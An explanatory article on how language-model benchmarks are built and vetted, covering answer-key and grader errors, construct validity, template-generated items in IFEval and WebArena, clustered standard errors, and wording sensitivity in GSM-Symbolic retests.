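# How language-model benchmarks are built and vetted: template-written instructions, second-reviewer checks and filtering by model disagreement

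## What a benchmark item is and what makes a benchmark valid

A benchmark for language models is a fixed set of questions or tasks and a rule for scoring the answers. Researchers run a model through the whole set and publish its score, which is the share of answers that the rule accepts. People then read the score as a fact about the model, so they take a high score on a set of mathematics problems as evidence that the model can do mathematics. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), an interdisciplinary review, gathered around 100 publications from 2014 to 2024 on the limits of this practice.

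Some benchmark problems start with individual questions, and many builders try to prevent them in three steps. They write the instructions from templates (fixed sentence patterns with slots to fill), ask a second person to check each question for ambiguity, and remove questions on which strong models systematically disagree. To judge whether these steps are enough, we need to know how a question can go wrong and what a good test would be.

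### The parts of an item

An item is one test question or task. It consists of an instruction, any materials that go with it (a passage, a photograph, a folder of files), a key and a grader. The key is the answer or end state that the benchmark counts as correct. The grader, which can be a rule, a program, a person or another model, compares a response with the key.

In a simple item from GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems, Peter buys 20 popsicles at $0.25 each and 4 ice cream bars at $0.50 each, and the instruction asks for the total in dollars. The key is 7. On the public leaderboard HELM, the grader is a program that picks out the last number in the response and compares it with the key.

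An item can be defective even when its instruction is clear and its answer key is right, if the grader marks correct answers wrong. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025) describes a grader that accepted "$7" but rejected "$7.00", so a model that copied the question's price format lost the point. The same grader failed to match "15.0" with "15", and it sometimes graded a number that the model had only restated from the question.

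An item's answer key can also be wrong. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues, 2025) gives an example about someone who has some candies and 14 bags with equal numbers of cookies, 28 cookies in all. The question is how many bags of cookies there are. The key is 2, the number of cookies in each bag, but the correct answer is 14, which is given in the item's first sentence.

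Vendrow and colleagues could keep that item by correcting its answer key. They deleted others because the instruction or the materials were faulty. In one GSM8K problem, the number of cattle stalls changes from ten to twenty halfway through. A high-school mathematics question asks about a curve without giving its equations. Another item shows a photograph of a baby and asks whether the baby is wearing socks, but the photograph does not make this clear.

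Here, an instruction is ambiguous when it has two or more reasonable readings with different correct answers. Truong and colleagues found an example in AIR-Bench, a safety benchmark. The item asks, in heavy slang, for a story about a scheming "South Asian bird tech entrepreneur", to test whether a model will write a negative stereotype. "Bird" is slang for a woman. Models that missed this and wrote about actual birds scored better than models that understood the request.

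Some faults come from a mismatch between the parts of an item. For *Benchmark Factory* (2026), three engineers checked 58 grader verdicts on automatically built programming tasks and rated five of them wrong. In all five, the grader had failed the AI agent for leaving out details, such as particular code values, that were in the reference solution but not in the task description. The fault could be assigned to the instruction for omitting the details or to the grader for requiring them, so classifications differ. *HLE-Verified* (2026), an audit of the expert-written question set Humanity's Last Exam, uses 19 categories: five for the problem, ten for the reference reasoning and four for the answer. For graders that use a rubric, a written list of criteria, *Are We Grading Properly?* (2026) adds further types, including criteria that rely on subjective terms, criteria that demand things the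 instruction never asked for, and missing criteria for things it did ask for.

### Hard items and defective items

When every model fails an item, the score alone cannot show whether the item is hard or broken. Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, had physicists separate the two in six physics benchmarks. A subfield expert first checked whether the problem was well posed and the key correct, and counted the failure as a benchmark error if either was not the case. Otherwise, the expert checked the model's answer, allowing for equivalent forms and conventions, and attributed the failure to either the model or the grader. An item is hard if it is well posed, its key is correct and models still answer it wrongly.

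One benchmark item describes three balls on a table, tied together by a rope, with a fourth ball resting on top. Each ball weighs P, and the task is to find the tension T in the rope. The model answered T = P/(3√6), and the answer key was T = (√6/18)P. The two are equal, since multiplying the top and bottom of the model's answer by √6 gives √6P/(3 × 6). But the grader, a program that measures how much two expressions differ as written, gave the model's answer a score of zero.

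In the three benchmarks that draw on existing exercises and exams or on comparable problems, the auditors examined only questions that GPT-5.6-Sol failed on every attempt. They traced 148 of these 152 failures to the benchmark or the grader and four to the model. This does not show how common faulty items are overall, but it means that a strong model's failures may be a poor guide to what it cannot do.

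It is not always clear whether an item is hard or defective, because part of a physicist's skill is deciding which assumptions a problem calls for. Ansari and colleagues treat a missing assumption as a defect only if the answer depends on it and a reader cannot infer it unambiguously from the problem. Two competent experts could disagree about whether a problem meets those conditions, and therefore about whether a model's failure on it reflects the model's ability.

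Difficulty for models also does not track difficulty for people. Vendrow and colleagues kept an item in which someone stirs coffee with a pen and regrets it because "it got full of ink". Most of the models they tested in early 2025 failed to identify "it" as the coffee. The item is sound and easy for people, so the models' failure was real. Conversely, every model may read an ambiguous question the way its writer did, in which case their answers do not reveal the ambiguity.

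### Validity and reliability

Even a set of sound items can add up to a poor test. Psychologists faced this problem with traits that nobody can observe directly, and Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, set out the concept that researchers on AI evaluation now borrow. The construct is the ability or tendency that the builder wants to measure. Construct validity is the degree to which scores support claims about the construct. Reliability is a more modest property, the degree to which a measurement gives the same result when somebody repeats it. (Vendrow and colleagues use the word differently, for a model's ability to answer simple questions without slips.)

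A test can be reliable without being valid. τ-bench, a benchmark for AI customer-service agents, includes some airline requests that are deliberately impossible, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, which the agent should recognise and refuse. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) tested an agent that only returns empty responses. It passed 38% of the airline tasks, compared with 35% for an agent built on GPT-4o. Anyone who repeats the run should get 38% again, because the agent always responds the same way. The result is therefore highly reliable, but it isn't evidence of customer-service skill, because the agent can't look up a booking or interpret a fare rule.

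Averaging over many runs reduces random error, such as a model's luck on a particular run, but leaves systematic error unchanged. Agreement between scorers doesn't rule out systematic error either. In *Measurement Without Validity*, Caban (2026) imagines judges who agree perfectly about an agent's conversations with a badly calibrated simulated customer. Their agreement shows only that they all saw the same distorted material.

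Zhu and colleagues set two conditions for a valid agent benchmark. A task should be solvable if and only if the agent has the target capability, and the grader should report success if and only if the task has succeeded. The empty agent shows how a benchmark can violate the first condition, since it passes tasks without having the capability. SWE-bench Verified, a set of software problems, does not meet the second condition, because an incorrect repair can still pass the tests that serve as its grader.

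Evidence for construct validity comes in several forms, and three matter most here:

- Content validity is the degree to which the items cover all the important aspects of the construct. Caban's example is a benchmark of tool use that includes only the behaviour easiest to score automatically, such as whether a call to a program succeeds.
- Convergent validity is the degree to which scores correlate with other measures of the same construct. Such a correlation means less if the other benchmark contains many of the same questions.
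- Predictive validity is the degree to which scores forecast something outside the test. In the standard study, as Cronbach and Meehl describe it, the investigator gives the test, obtains an independent measure of the outcome for the same subjects, and computes the correlation. For a customer-service benchmark the outcome might be the share of real complaints that each agent resolves.

### What a review of 445 benchmarks found

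In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) examined how much attention builders of language-model benchmarks pay to validity. They started with 46,114 articles from the proceedings of six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, beginning in 2018 or 2020, depending on the conference, and ending in 2024. A keyword search narrowed these to 2,189, and a language model then narrowed them to 522 by screening titles and abstracts. Finally, 29 reviewers read those articles, kept 445 and answered the same questions about each one, covering what the benchmark measures, which tasks it uses, how it is scored and what claims it is meant to support.

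Constructed tasks, which are artificial ones such as questions about the beliefs of characters in an invented conversation, appeared in 40.7% of the benchmarks, and 28.5% used nothing else. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. Convenience sampling, or taking items from whatever datasets are easy to get, supplied all the items in 12.3% of the benchmarks and some of them in another 27.0%. Items written for another purpose may not measure what the new benchmark is meant to measure. Bean and colleagues give the example of exams that forbid calculators, where examiners chose numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a good score does not predict performance on larger numbers.

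Only 16.0% of the benchmarks used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, so many reported gaps between models may be due to chance. Just over half (53.4%) offered evidence of their construct validity, though the standard was low, since an argument that the tasks resemble real work counted as evidence.

These percentages are less precise than their decimals suggest. Most articles had a single primary reviewer. In a sample of 46 articles that two people coded independently, agreement was lowest on some of the questions behind the headline figures: 31.7% on how realistic the tasks were, 37.8% on the sampling method and 53.7% on whether the article addressed its own validity. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies release without a conference paper. Its broad finding, that weaknesses are common at every stage from definition to scoring, does not depend on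 the exact numbers.

A later paper by one of the reviewers, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026), tries to quantify construct validity by fitting a statistical model to many benchmark results at once. In the statistical model, a language model's size affects its underlying capabilities, and those capabilities, plus measurement error, determine its scores. The resulting estimates predicted results on unseen benchmarks better than an earlier method that ignored measurement error.

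### One item and three steps

Suppose a builder wants to measure how well an AI assistant manages a calendar. The builder writes the template "Move my meeting with [person] to [day] at [time]", and a script fills the slots several hundred times. One resulting item is "Move my meeting with Dana to next Friday at 3 pm". The item's materials are a mock calendar on which today is Wednesday 3 June. The answer key shows Dana's one-to-one meeting at 3 pm on Friday 12 June, and the grader is a program that compares the assistant's final calendar with the key.

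A second reviewer objects to "next Friday" because, on a Wednesday, some people would mean the 5th and others the 12th. The builder puts the date into the slot instead, and the reviewer approves the item. The reviewer checked the sentence but not the calendar, so neither of them notices that the calendar has two meetings with Dana, a one-to-one and a project review.

The builder then gives the item to five strong models. Three move the one-to-one and two move the project review. The builder removes the item because disagreement among models can mean that it is unclear. If all five had moved the project review, they would have disagreed with the answer key, and the builder would have suspected the key first. If all five had moved the one-to-one, they would have matched the key, and the defective item would have entered the benchmark.

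*Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes versions of second-reviewer checks and filtering by model disagreement in a benchmark on Indian financial regulation. A language model answered a sample of items using only the source passages, and its answers matched the key on 90.7% of them. The builders removed the genuinely disputed items, about 1.3% of the initial set. A second person also answered 180 items without seeing the key, a more demanding check than reading an item and approving it.

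### The argument behind the steps

Builders who rely on all three steps need something like the following argument, whether or not they spell it out.

1. Uniform wording makes scores comparable. If all instructions follow the same pattern, a difference in scores reflects ability and not luck with the phrasing.
2. A second reader notices ambiguity, so most unclear items never reach the models.
3. Strong models disagree, with one another or with the key, on any bad item that survives the reader.
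4. The items left after removal measure the construct.

If all four premises hold, the final score measures what the benchmark claims to measure. The second and third premises describe successive checks, first by a reader and then by a panel of models. The panel therefore matters most for problems the reader misses, and it helps only if models and readers miss different problems.

The fourth premise concerns the whole collection, so it does not follow from the other three, which concern the quality of individual items. Several hundred flawless items about moving meetings would reveal little about a model's ability to manage a calendar if none involved a time zone or a declined invitation. Removing the items that models disagree on can also make coverage worse, if those are mostly the difficult ones. The premises are examined in order below, starting with the template.

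## How instructions are written from templates

Templates keep the wording of instructions uniform, which is meant to make scores comparable. But a mistake in a template is repeated in every item written from it.

### From a pattern to an item

To produce items, a template needs a pattern with slots, fillers for the slots, rules about which fillers can go together, and a way to get the answer key for each combination. ServiceNow's *Removing LLM-Based Evaluation*, part of the software company's documentation for a benchmark of web tasks, gives an example about an online shop.

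1. The pattern is "Get the monthly count of successful orders from [start month] to [end month] [year]", with a further slot for the answer format.
2. The fillers are May, December and 2022, plus a sentence asking for a list that pairs each month with its count.
3. Putting the fillers into the slots gives the finished instruction. The benchmark stores it as task 107, along with the number of its template, 270.
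4. The key is the list of counts for those months, and the grader compares the agent's list with it.

Task 108 uses the same template for January to May 2023. ServiceNow's *Welcome to WebArena-Verified* lists the task's answer key as 12, 7, 5, 9 and 5 monthly orders. Changing the dates produced a new question, but the builders still had to get five new numbers from the shop's records.

The rules about fillers are easy to overlook. In this template, the start month must come before the end month, and the shop must have orders from that year. A script that picked months at random would eventually produce a request for the orders from December to May 2022.

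Educational testing has used the same method for decades under the name automatic item generation. A subject specialist writes an "item model", such as a word problem about two trains, and a computer varies the names and numbers. Specialists in the field call the elements that change an item's difficulty "radicals" and those that change only its surface "incidentals". In the train problem, a passenger's name should be an incidental, but changing a speed from 10 to 7.35 would probably make the problem harder.

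### IFEval

*Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) introduced IFEval, a benchmark built from instructions that a simple program can check. It has 541 prompts, each containing at least one of 25 types of instruction. Some types set a number of words or bullet points, and others forbid commas or particular words. If an instruction asks for at most 300 words, the program counts the words in the response and compares the total with 300. Nobody has to write a separate answer key, because the program uses the same value that fills the slot in the instruction's template.

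The simplest way to make such prompts is to attach several instructions to a request like "write an essay". Zhou and colleagues saw two problems with this. The instructions may conflict, for example if one calls for five paragraphs and another for fewer than 20 words. And if every prompt used the same phrasing, a high score might only show that a model copes well with that phrasing. They therefore worked in four steps:

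1. They attached one to three randomly chosen instructions to each base request.
2. They showed a language model a few examples, used it to identify illogical prompts, and removed those prompts.
3. They used a language model again to rephrase the remaining prompts.
4. They checked and edited the rephrased prompts by hand, one by one.

A fixed rule could catch some conflicts between instructions. For instance, the instruction to write in capital letters also requires English, so a script could avoid pairing it with an instruction to answer in German. Other conflicts take judgement to spot, such as a request for five paragraphs in under 20 words, which is possible but silly.

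Rephrasing in the third step makes the instructions somewhat less uniform. It can also create a mismatch between an instruction and its program. For example, "at most 300 words" could become "about 300 words" while the program still enforces the old limit. The manual check in the fourth step protects against this.

Even checkable instructions have borderline cases. If the instruction is to end an email with "P.S. I do like the cake" and the model puts that sentence in bold, the formatting marks can make an exact comparison fail. Zhou and colleagues also report a "loose" score, for which the program tries every combination of removing the formatting marks, the first line and the last line, and accepts the response if any of the eight resulting versions passes. This raised the share of prompts on which the model followed every instruction from 76.89% to 79.30% for GPT-4, and from 43.07% to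 46.95% for PaLM 2 S, a smaller Google model. The loose score can also pass responses that it should fail, such as one that is too long until its first line is removed.

Researchers still use IFEval. *Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following* (2026) reports results on it and on IFBench, a harder successor with 58 types of constraint.

### WebArena

*WebArena* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023) uses templates for longer tasks. An AI agent carries out requests by clicking and typing on working copies of several kinds of website, including a shop, a discussion forum and the software development site GitLab.

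The writers explored the sites and wrote requests that took more than one or two actions. They then turned each request into a template by replacing parts of it with slots. For example, "Create a Reddit account identical to my GitLab one" became "create a [site1] account identical to my [site2] one", whose slots can also be filled with GitLab and the shop. This produced 241 templates and 812 tasks, an average of about 3.4 tasks per template, though the paper gives 3.3.

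In IFEval the values in a template's slots determine the answer key, but in WebArena people had to find most of the answers on the sites. Two annotators answered each question, and a third resolved any disagreement. The grader checks whether the agent's answer matches the key exactly, whether it contains the key, or whether a language model judges the two to mean the same. For tasks that change a website, a program inspects the result, for example by checking that a new post is in the right forum and contains the requested words.

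Some tasks are impossible on purpose. One asks for the shop's contact number, which the site does not provide, and the key is "N/A".

### What a template secures

A template keeps the wording uniform and lets a builder change one filler while keeping everything else constant. In WebArena, "Fork metaseq" and "Fork all repos from Facebook" come from the same template. The first requires the agent to copy one code repository, and the second is harder because the agent has to repeat the operation many times. In educational testing, a feature that changes a question's difficulty is called a "radical" and one that doesn't is called an "incidental", so this filler is a radical even though it looks like an incidental.

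Models often complete some tasks from a template and fail others. In an analysis of 61 templates, GPT-4 completed every task for only four of them, and in many cases a model completed just one version of a task. A builder who keeps only one task per template may therefore get an easy or a hard one by chance.

Giving every model the same wording makes a comparison repeatable but does not guarantee that it is neutral, because the result can depend on the wording chosen. Zhou and colleagues tested GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 agents on WebArena with and without a general instruction to stop if a task seemed impossible, giving both models the same text each time. With the instruction, GPT-4 completed 11.70% of tasks and GPT-3.5 completed 8.75%. Without it, GPT-4 completed 14.41% and GPT-3.5 completed 6.16%, so the gap between them grew from about 3 points to about 8.

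Templates also make new items quick to write, but checking them can take a lot of work. *WebChoreArena* (2025), a benchmark of tedious tasks on the WebArena sites, has 532 tasks from 117 templates, about 4.5 per template. Its builders spent more than 300 hours on refinement, partly because many ambiguities appeared only when an agent tried the tasks. An extra IFEval item takes much less work because an existing program can grade it.

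### How templates fail

Some bad fillers are obvious. If both slots in the account template receive "GitLab", the agent has to create a GitLab account identical to the user's existing one. Other fillers cause problems only on a particular website. *WebChoreArena* describes how, on WebArena's map, a search for "cafe near NYU" works because "cafe" is one of the map's categories, but "Starbucks near NYU" does not. "CMU" and "Carnegie Mellon University" return slightly different locations. These map fillers all produce sensible instructions, so reading the instructions alone would not reveal the problem.

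A value filled into a template can also make a task impossible by accident, and such tasks are easy to confuse with the ones WebArena makes impossible on purpose. One task asks the agent to buy the highest-rated product in a category for under $20. The answer key lists this as impossible because the site does not sort by rating and the category has too many products. An agent bought a product with a 100% rating, and the grader marked it as a failure. Whether the agent was right depends on whether other products also had a 100% rating, and the instruction does not cover ties.

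A bad pattern does more damage than a bad filler. One WebArena task asks for the "full address" of all US international airports within a 60 km drive of Niagara Falls. Another uses the same phrase for airports within 30 km of a museum. "Full address" might or might not include the county and the country, and agents answered in different formats that were hard to grade consistently. Correcting one task would leave the same problem in the others. (A later section describes bad labels that auditors traced to templates for restyling a request.)

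### When the grader misses the point

A grader can also check whether a response follows the wording of an instruction but not whether it serves the instruction's purpose. One IFEval prompt asks who built the first artificial ice rink and sets a limit of 487 words. The program checks only the limit, so a short answer that names the wrong person passes. This is defensible if the benchmark is meant to measure obedience to formatting rules, but the score is not evidence that the model gives useful answers.

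In WebArena, one task asks for the name and email address of the customer with a certain phone number. The grader accepts any answer that contains both, so an agent could pass by copying out the entire customer list. Zhu and colleagues estimate that problems with text matching make WebArena overstate agents' performance by 5.2%. The language model that grades some answers also makes mistakes. When asked how long it takes to walk from MIT to Harvard and then drive to the airport, an agent answered 45 minutes plus 8, or 53. The language model accepted this, although the reference answer was 63 minutes.

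Errors in the other direction are also common. *WebChoreArena* reviewed 229 WebArena tasks that three agents had all failed. About 134 had a defect: 75 had an annotation error, such as a wrong key or an ambiguous instruction, and 59 had a grading problem. A typical grading problem was requiring an exact text match without telling the agent to return only the answer. The 134 tasks are about a fifth of the 684 tasks outside the map site. The true share could be higher, because the review excluded tasks that any of the agents had passed.

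In *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite*, Gan, He and colleagues (2026) reviewed individual runs marked as failures for agents built on GPT-5.5, using a subset of 165 tasks. In four settings, they found that between 9 and 14 of the tasks marked as failures were successes. Correcting these errors raised the scores by 5.45 to 8.49 percentage points. They cite an earlier benchmark of graders, *AgentRewardBench* (2025), which also found that rule-based graders can undercount successes.

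These errors affected a comparison as well as the totals. One agent passed 49 tasks when it had 15 steps and only 43 when it had 25. After human review, the figures were 58 and 57, so most of the apparent decline came from grading errors. The corrected scores may still be too high, because Gan and colleagues reviewed only failures and would not have found answers that the grader wrongly accepted.

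### What the re-audit changed

Several groups have repaired parts of WebArena. *Surfer 2* (2025), for example, reports a manual review of the dataset that corrected 71 tasks with wrong labels. If groups fix different tasks, their scores are no longer comparable.

*WebArena Verified*, a more complete repair from 2025, audited all 812 tasks, clarified ambiguous instructions and corrected graders that did not match their tasks. On the one agent evaluated, the new version reduced false negatives (successes marked as failures) by about 11%.

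The main change is that agents now answer in a fixed structure. An agent states whether it was retrieving information, navigating to a page or changing something, then whether it succeeded, and finally gives any results. Under the old rules, an agent that misunderstood a request for information could pass by reaching the right page without returning the information. The new grader rejects this because the agent states the wrong type of action.

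The grader also converts values to a standard form before comparing them, so "Jan" matches "January". It checks actions using a record of the traffic between the browser and the website, so researchers can regrade old runs without restarting the sites.

Builders can make many of the repairs by changing the template. The order-count template from the start of this section has a slot for the answer format, so a builder can specify the format for every item that uses the template. For the airport task, ServiceNow's *v1.0.0* has a new format with fields for each airport's name, state and zip code. This removes the disagreement over "full address", but the agent no longer has to give a street.

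Another repair replaced the template question "What are the main criticisms of this product?" with an instruction to list the titles of all reviews with two stars or fewer. A program can grade the new version exactly, but the task now tests whether an agent can filter a list rather than summarise opinions. The benchmark became more reliable but lost some coverage of the skills it is meant to measure. Whether the change was worthwhile depends on how many other items require summarising.

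Scores on the repaired benchmark also need a version number, because the size of its "hard" subset differs between the paper (137 tasks) and ServiceNow's listing for the released software (258). *Web$hell* (2026) reports results on 789 of the 812 tasks because its authors could not download the copy of Wikipedia that the other 23 depend on.

### How many independent items there are

Even if every item is sound, 812 items from 241 templates provide less information than 812 unrelated ones. An agent that cannot find the shop's order report will probably fail both task 107 and task 108, so the second failure adds little information. The usual standard error, which measures how much a score would vary from one sample of items to another, is calculated as if the items were unrelated.

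Suppose that there are k templates with m items each, that every item's result has variance σ², and that the results of two items from the same template have correlation r. The variance of the total score on one template is the sum of m variances and m(m − 1) covariances:

mσ² + m(m − 1)rσ² = mσ²[1 + (m − 1)r]

If the templates are independent of one another, the total over k templates has k times this variance. Dividing by (km)² gives the variance of the average score:

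(σ²/km) × [1 + (m − 1)r]

The first part is the ordinary variance formula for km independent items. The part in brackets is the design effect, the factor by which shared templates increase the variance. Dividing the number of items by the design effect gives the effective number of items, which is the number of independent items that would be equally informative.

For WebArena, m is about 3.4. If r is 0.5, the design effect is about 2.2 and the effective number of items is about 370. The table shows how the result changes with r for a model that passes half of the tasks.

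| Assumed r | Design effect | Effective number of items | Standard error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 812 | 1.8 |
| 0.2 | 1.5 | 550 | 2.1 |
| 0.5 | 2.2 | 370 | 2.6 |
| 0.8 | 2.9 | 280 | 3.0 |
| 1 | 3.4 | 241 | 3.2 |

With r at 0.5, the 95% confidence interval is about 5 points on either side of the score. Treating the items as independent would give about 3.4 points.

The 0.5 is an assumption, but WebArena's original results suggest that r is well above 0 and below 1. GPT-4 completed about 117 tasks. If its successes had been independent, they would have fallen in close to 100 templates, or somewhat fewer if some templates have many more tasks than others, but the published analysis of templates with successes covers only 61. If r were 1, GPT-4 would have completed either all or none of the tasks in each template, and it rarely completed all of them.

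Researchers can cluster the standard error by template instead of guessing r. They subtract the average score from each item's result (1 for a pass, 0 for a failure) and add up the differences within each template. Then they square these totals, add the squares, take the square root and divide by the number of items. If items from the same template tend to pass or fail together, the totals are large and so is the standard error. To compare two models on the same items, researchers can apply this procedure to the difference between the models' results on each item.

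Clustering is appropriate if the 241 templates represent a wider range of tasks people might give an agent. Someone who cares only about these 812 tasks has no sampling error from the choice of items, just the variation between runs. But most readers of a benchmark want to know how an agent will do on other tasks, so the larger, clustered standard error is usually the right one.

Templates with many tasks also count for more in an ordinary average, so *WebArena Verified* reports an average that weights each template equally, with 95% confidence intervals. The original paper's human score of 78.24% was based on one task from each of 170 templates, while the models' scores were based on all 812 tasks, so the comparison between humans and models mixes two ways of weighting the templates.

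Shared templates reduce the precision of scores most when each template produces many items. If a benchmark had 541 items from 25 templates, or about 22 each, a correlation of 0.1 between scores on items from the same template would reduce the effective number of independent items to about 180. IFEval has the same totals, but its prompts can combine several types of instruction and vary in wording, so this calculation does not apply to it directly. Writing new templates usually improves precision more than adding fillers to old ones.

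## Whether results on templated items carry over to other wordings

If every calendar item reads "Move my meeting with [person] to [day] at [time]", differences in phrasing cannot explain a gap between two assistants' scores. But users will phrase their requests in many other ways. A score from one template might not hold when the person and day change, when the request is paraphrased ("Can you push Dana back to Friday?"), or when the instruction is of a new kind, such as declining an invitation. These failures have different causes, and researchers have mostly studied them separately.

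### New fillers: GSM-Symbolic

GSM8K had been public for years, so a model might do well on it by remembering the questions. Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, turned 100 of its test questions into templates to see whether scores would change when the names and numbers did. A script filled each template 50 times, with constraints such as a whole-number answer. The resulting 5,000 items form 50 parallel tests, each with one version of all 100 questions.

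Most of the 25 models scored lower on the new versions. Gemma2-9b fell from 87% on the 100 original questions to an average of 79.1%, and Phi-3.5-mini fell from 88% to 82.1%. GPT-4o hardly changed, going from 95% to 94.9%. Changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names. Scores also varied among the 50 parallel tests, by more than 12 points for Gemma2-9b.

A further test added a clause that looks relevant but doesn't affect the answer. In one item, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The correct answer is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. On items with such clauses, GPT-4o scored 63.1% and o1-preview 77.4%. Phi-3-mini's accuracy fell from 80.7% without the extra clauses to 18.0% with them. Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that the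 models were matching patterns from their training data and not reasoning.

### Objections to GSM-Symbolic

*Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov, ICLR Blogposts, 2025) disputes much of the statistical case. Scores on the parallel tests will inevitably vary somewhat by chance. If a model has a 79% chance of getting each question right, its score on 100 questions will have a standard deviation of about 4 points. The observed standard deviation for Gemma2-9b was 3 points. It can be below 4 because all the tests share the same templates, and a question that a model almost always gets right adds little variation.

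The drop in the average is also uncertain, because the original score comes from only 100 questions. The 95% confidence interval for Gemma2-9b's original score of 87% runs from about 79% to 92%, which just includes its new score. Ivanova and colleagues tested each model separately and found that three of the 25 did significantly worse on the new versions and one did significantly better. Mirzadeh and colleagues had used a test that treats the original score as exact. They later acknowledged that most of the drops are not significant under their critics' assumptions.

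Two of those four significant results, Gemma-7b's fall from 50% to 25.6% and Llama3-8b's rise from 61% to 74.6%, may come from clerical errors. Both depend on GSM-Symbolic scores that are identical for the base model and its instruction-tuned version. The published table repeats scores this way for several models, which is unlikely to be a coincidence.

Separate tests on 100 questions can also miss a real drop of moderate size. In *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) reran 20 of the open models and analyzed the results with a statistical method that allows templates to differ in difficulty. They found significant changes for eight models, when chance alone would produce about one. Some models had trouble with the new versions, but far fewer than the original study implied.

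Part of that trouble came from larger numbers. In Mirzadeh and colleagues' example template, the original question has 62 toys, but the template allows only totals between 100 and 500. Ivanova and colleagues estimated how often two models would get all the arithmetic in this question right if they set it up perfectly. Moving from numbers close to the original to the template's ranges lowered the estimate from 86.6% to 82.1% for Phi-3.5-mini, and from 99.0% to 98.2% for Llama3-8b. Długosz and colleagues confirmed that numbers are larger across the dataset. When they adjusted for this, the change was no longer significant for four of the eight models. The builders had treated number size as what educational testing calls an incidental, a feature that doesn't affect difficulty, but for weak models it was a radical, a feature that does.

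Długosz and colleagues also tried four other ways of presenting the worked examples before each question. For five of the eight models, the drop was not significant under any of the four. So even a finding about fillers can depend on the wording around the question.

### New fillers on newer models

For stronger models, new names and numbers have little effect. Kutakh (2026), in *Reasoning, Code, or Both?*, tested Claude Haiku 4.5 on 1,000 GSM-Symbolic items and their originals. With ordinary step-by-step reasoning, the model solved 97.9% of the originals and 96.6% of the new versions. It solved only the original in 18 pairs and only the new version in five. The pairs come from 100 templates, so a few templates could account for most of the 18. The dataset was also public before the model's training ended, so memorisation may have helped.

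One question from Kutakh's study shows how a template can copy a defect from the original question. Pat has a flower bed 111 feet long, her flowers grow 12 inches wide, and she "needs to leave 1.5 feet between every plant". She already owns 17 flowers, and new ones cost $6 each. The answer key gives $342, which is the result of allowing 1.5 feet per plant, with 74 plants in total and 57 to buy. The model answered about $162 every time, which is the result of adding the flower's width to the gap, with 2.5 feet per plant, 44 plants in total and 27 to buy. Kutakh attributes the failure mainly to the model's understanding, but the model's reading fits the text better than the key does. Because the original question has the same fault, comparing scores on the original and new versions does not reveal it.

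The irrelevant-clause result also changed when it was retested. Apple, where most of the original team worked, did not release those items, so *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) created new ones. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a clause for each of 1,000 questions, and 945 were usable. GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 then answered them. On the full set, accuracy fell about as much as in the original study, but many of the clauses could reasonably affect the answer, such as a remark that an item cost €12 last month. GPT-5.5 judged only 117 clauses to be truly irrelevant, and on those items accuracy fell by 0 to 2 points, which is indistinguishable from zero.

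This suggests that ambiguous items caused much of the apparent failure, but it is not conclusive. A model selected which clauses to keep, so it may have discarded those most likely to mislead models. A sample of 117 is also too small to rule out a drop of a few points. Filtering with a second, less strict model, which kept 36% of the clauses instead of 12%, gave the same result. Nobody has reported how people answer the disputed items, which would help show whether the clauses are ambiguous or merely distracting. Distraction is a problem in other settings. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) found that reasoning models write longer reasoning and get fewer answers right as irrelevant material becomes more similar to the question.

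### Paraphrases and changes of format

Early evidence showed that formatting alone can greatly change a model's accuracy. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) changed only details such as capital letters, spacing and the punctuation after labels like "Passage" and "Answer". They sampled ten formats for each of 53 tasks and measured the difference between the highest and lowest accuracy. The median difference was 7.5 points, and the largest, for LLaMA-2-13B, was 76.

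Sclar and colleagues found that formats that suit one model often do not suit another, so the choice of format can change which model scores higher. When one of two LLaMA-2 models (13B and 70B) led by at least 2 points in one format, there was a 14% chance that the other led by at least 2 points in a different format. Uniform wording therefore does not guarantee comparable scores, because the shared template may favour one model.

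Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, replied that much of this sensitivity comes from the grader. They wrote 12 templates for each of six benchmarks and tested seven models. For multiple-choice questions, the usual grader ignores what the model writes and checks which option the model assigns the highest probability. With this grader, the accuracy of Gemma-2 on a set of school science questions ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When another language model read the written answers and compared them with the key, the standard deviation was 0.5 points. (The paper also gives a range of 17 points for the second method. That must be a mistake, because 12 scores with a standard deviation of 0.5 can differ by at most about 2.5.)

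The order of the models also became more stable. Hua and colleagues measured this with a rank correlation, which is 1 if two templates put the models in the same order and about 0 if the orders are unrelated. For the four open models on the science questions, the average rose from 0.30 to 0.92. On GPQA Diamond, a set of much harder science questions, it rose only from 0.15 to 0.50. The paper reports 0.90 for GPQA, but that figure includes three stronger commercial models, which are easier to tell apart from the rest. On mathematics problems, grading with a program that recognises equivalent expressions, instead of a language model, gave results about as stable.

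Wording still affects individual items even when grading improves. Human annotators checked answers to 50 questions per benchmark under all 12 templates. They reached the same verdict under every template for 73% of the questions, but for only 52% of those from GPQA. A model's average score can therefore stay stable across templates even if it gets many items right under one template and wrong under another.

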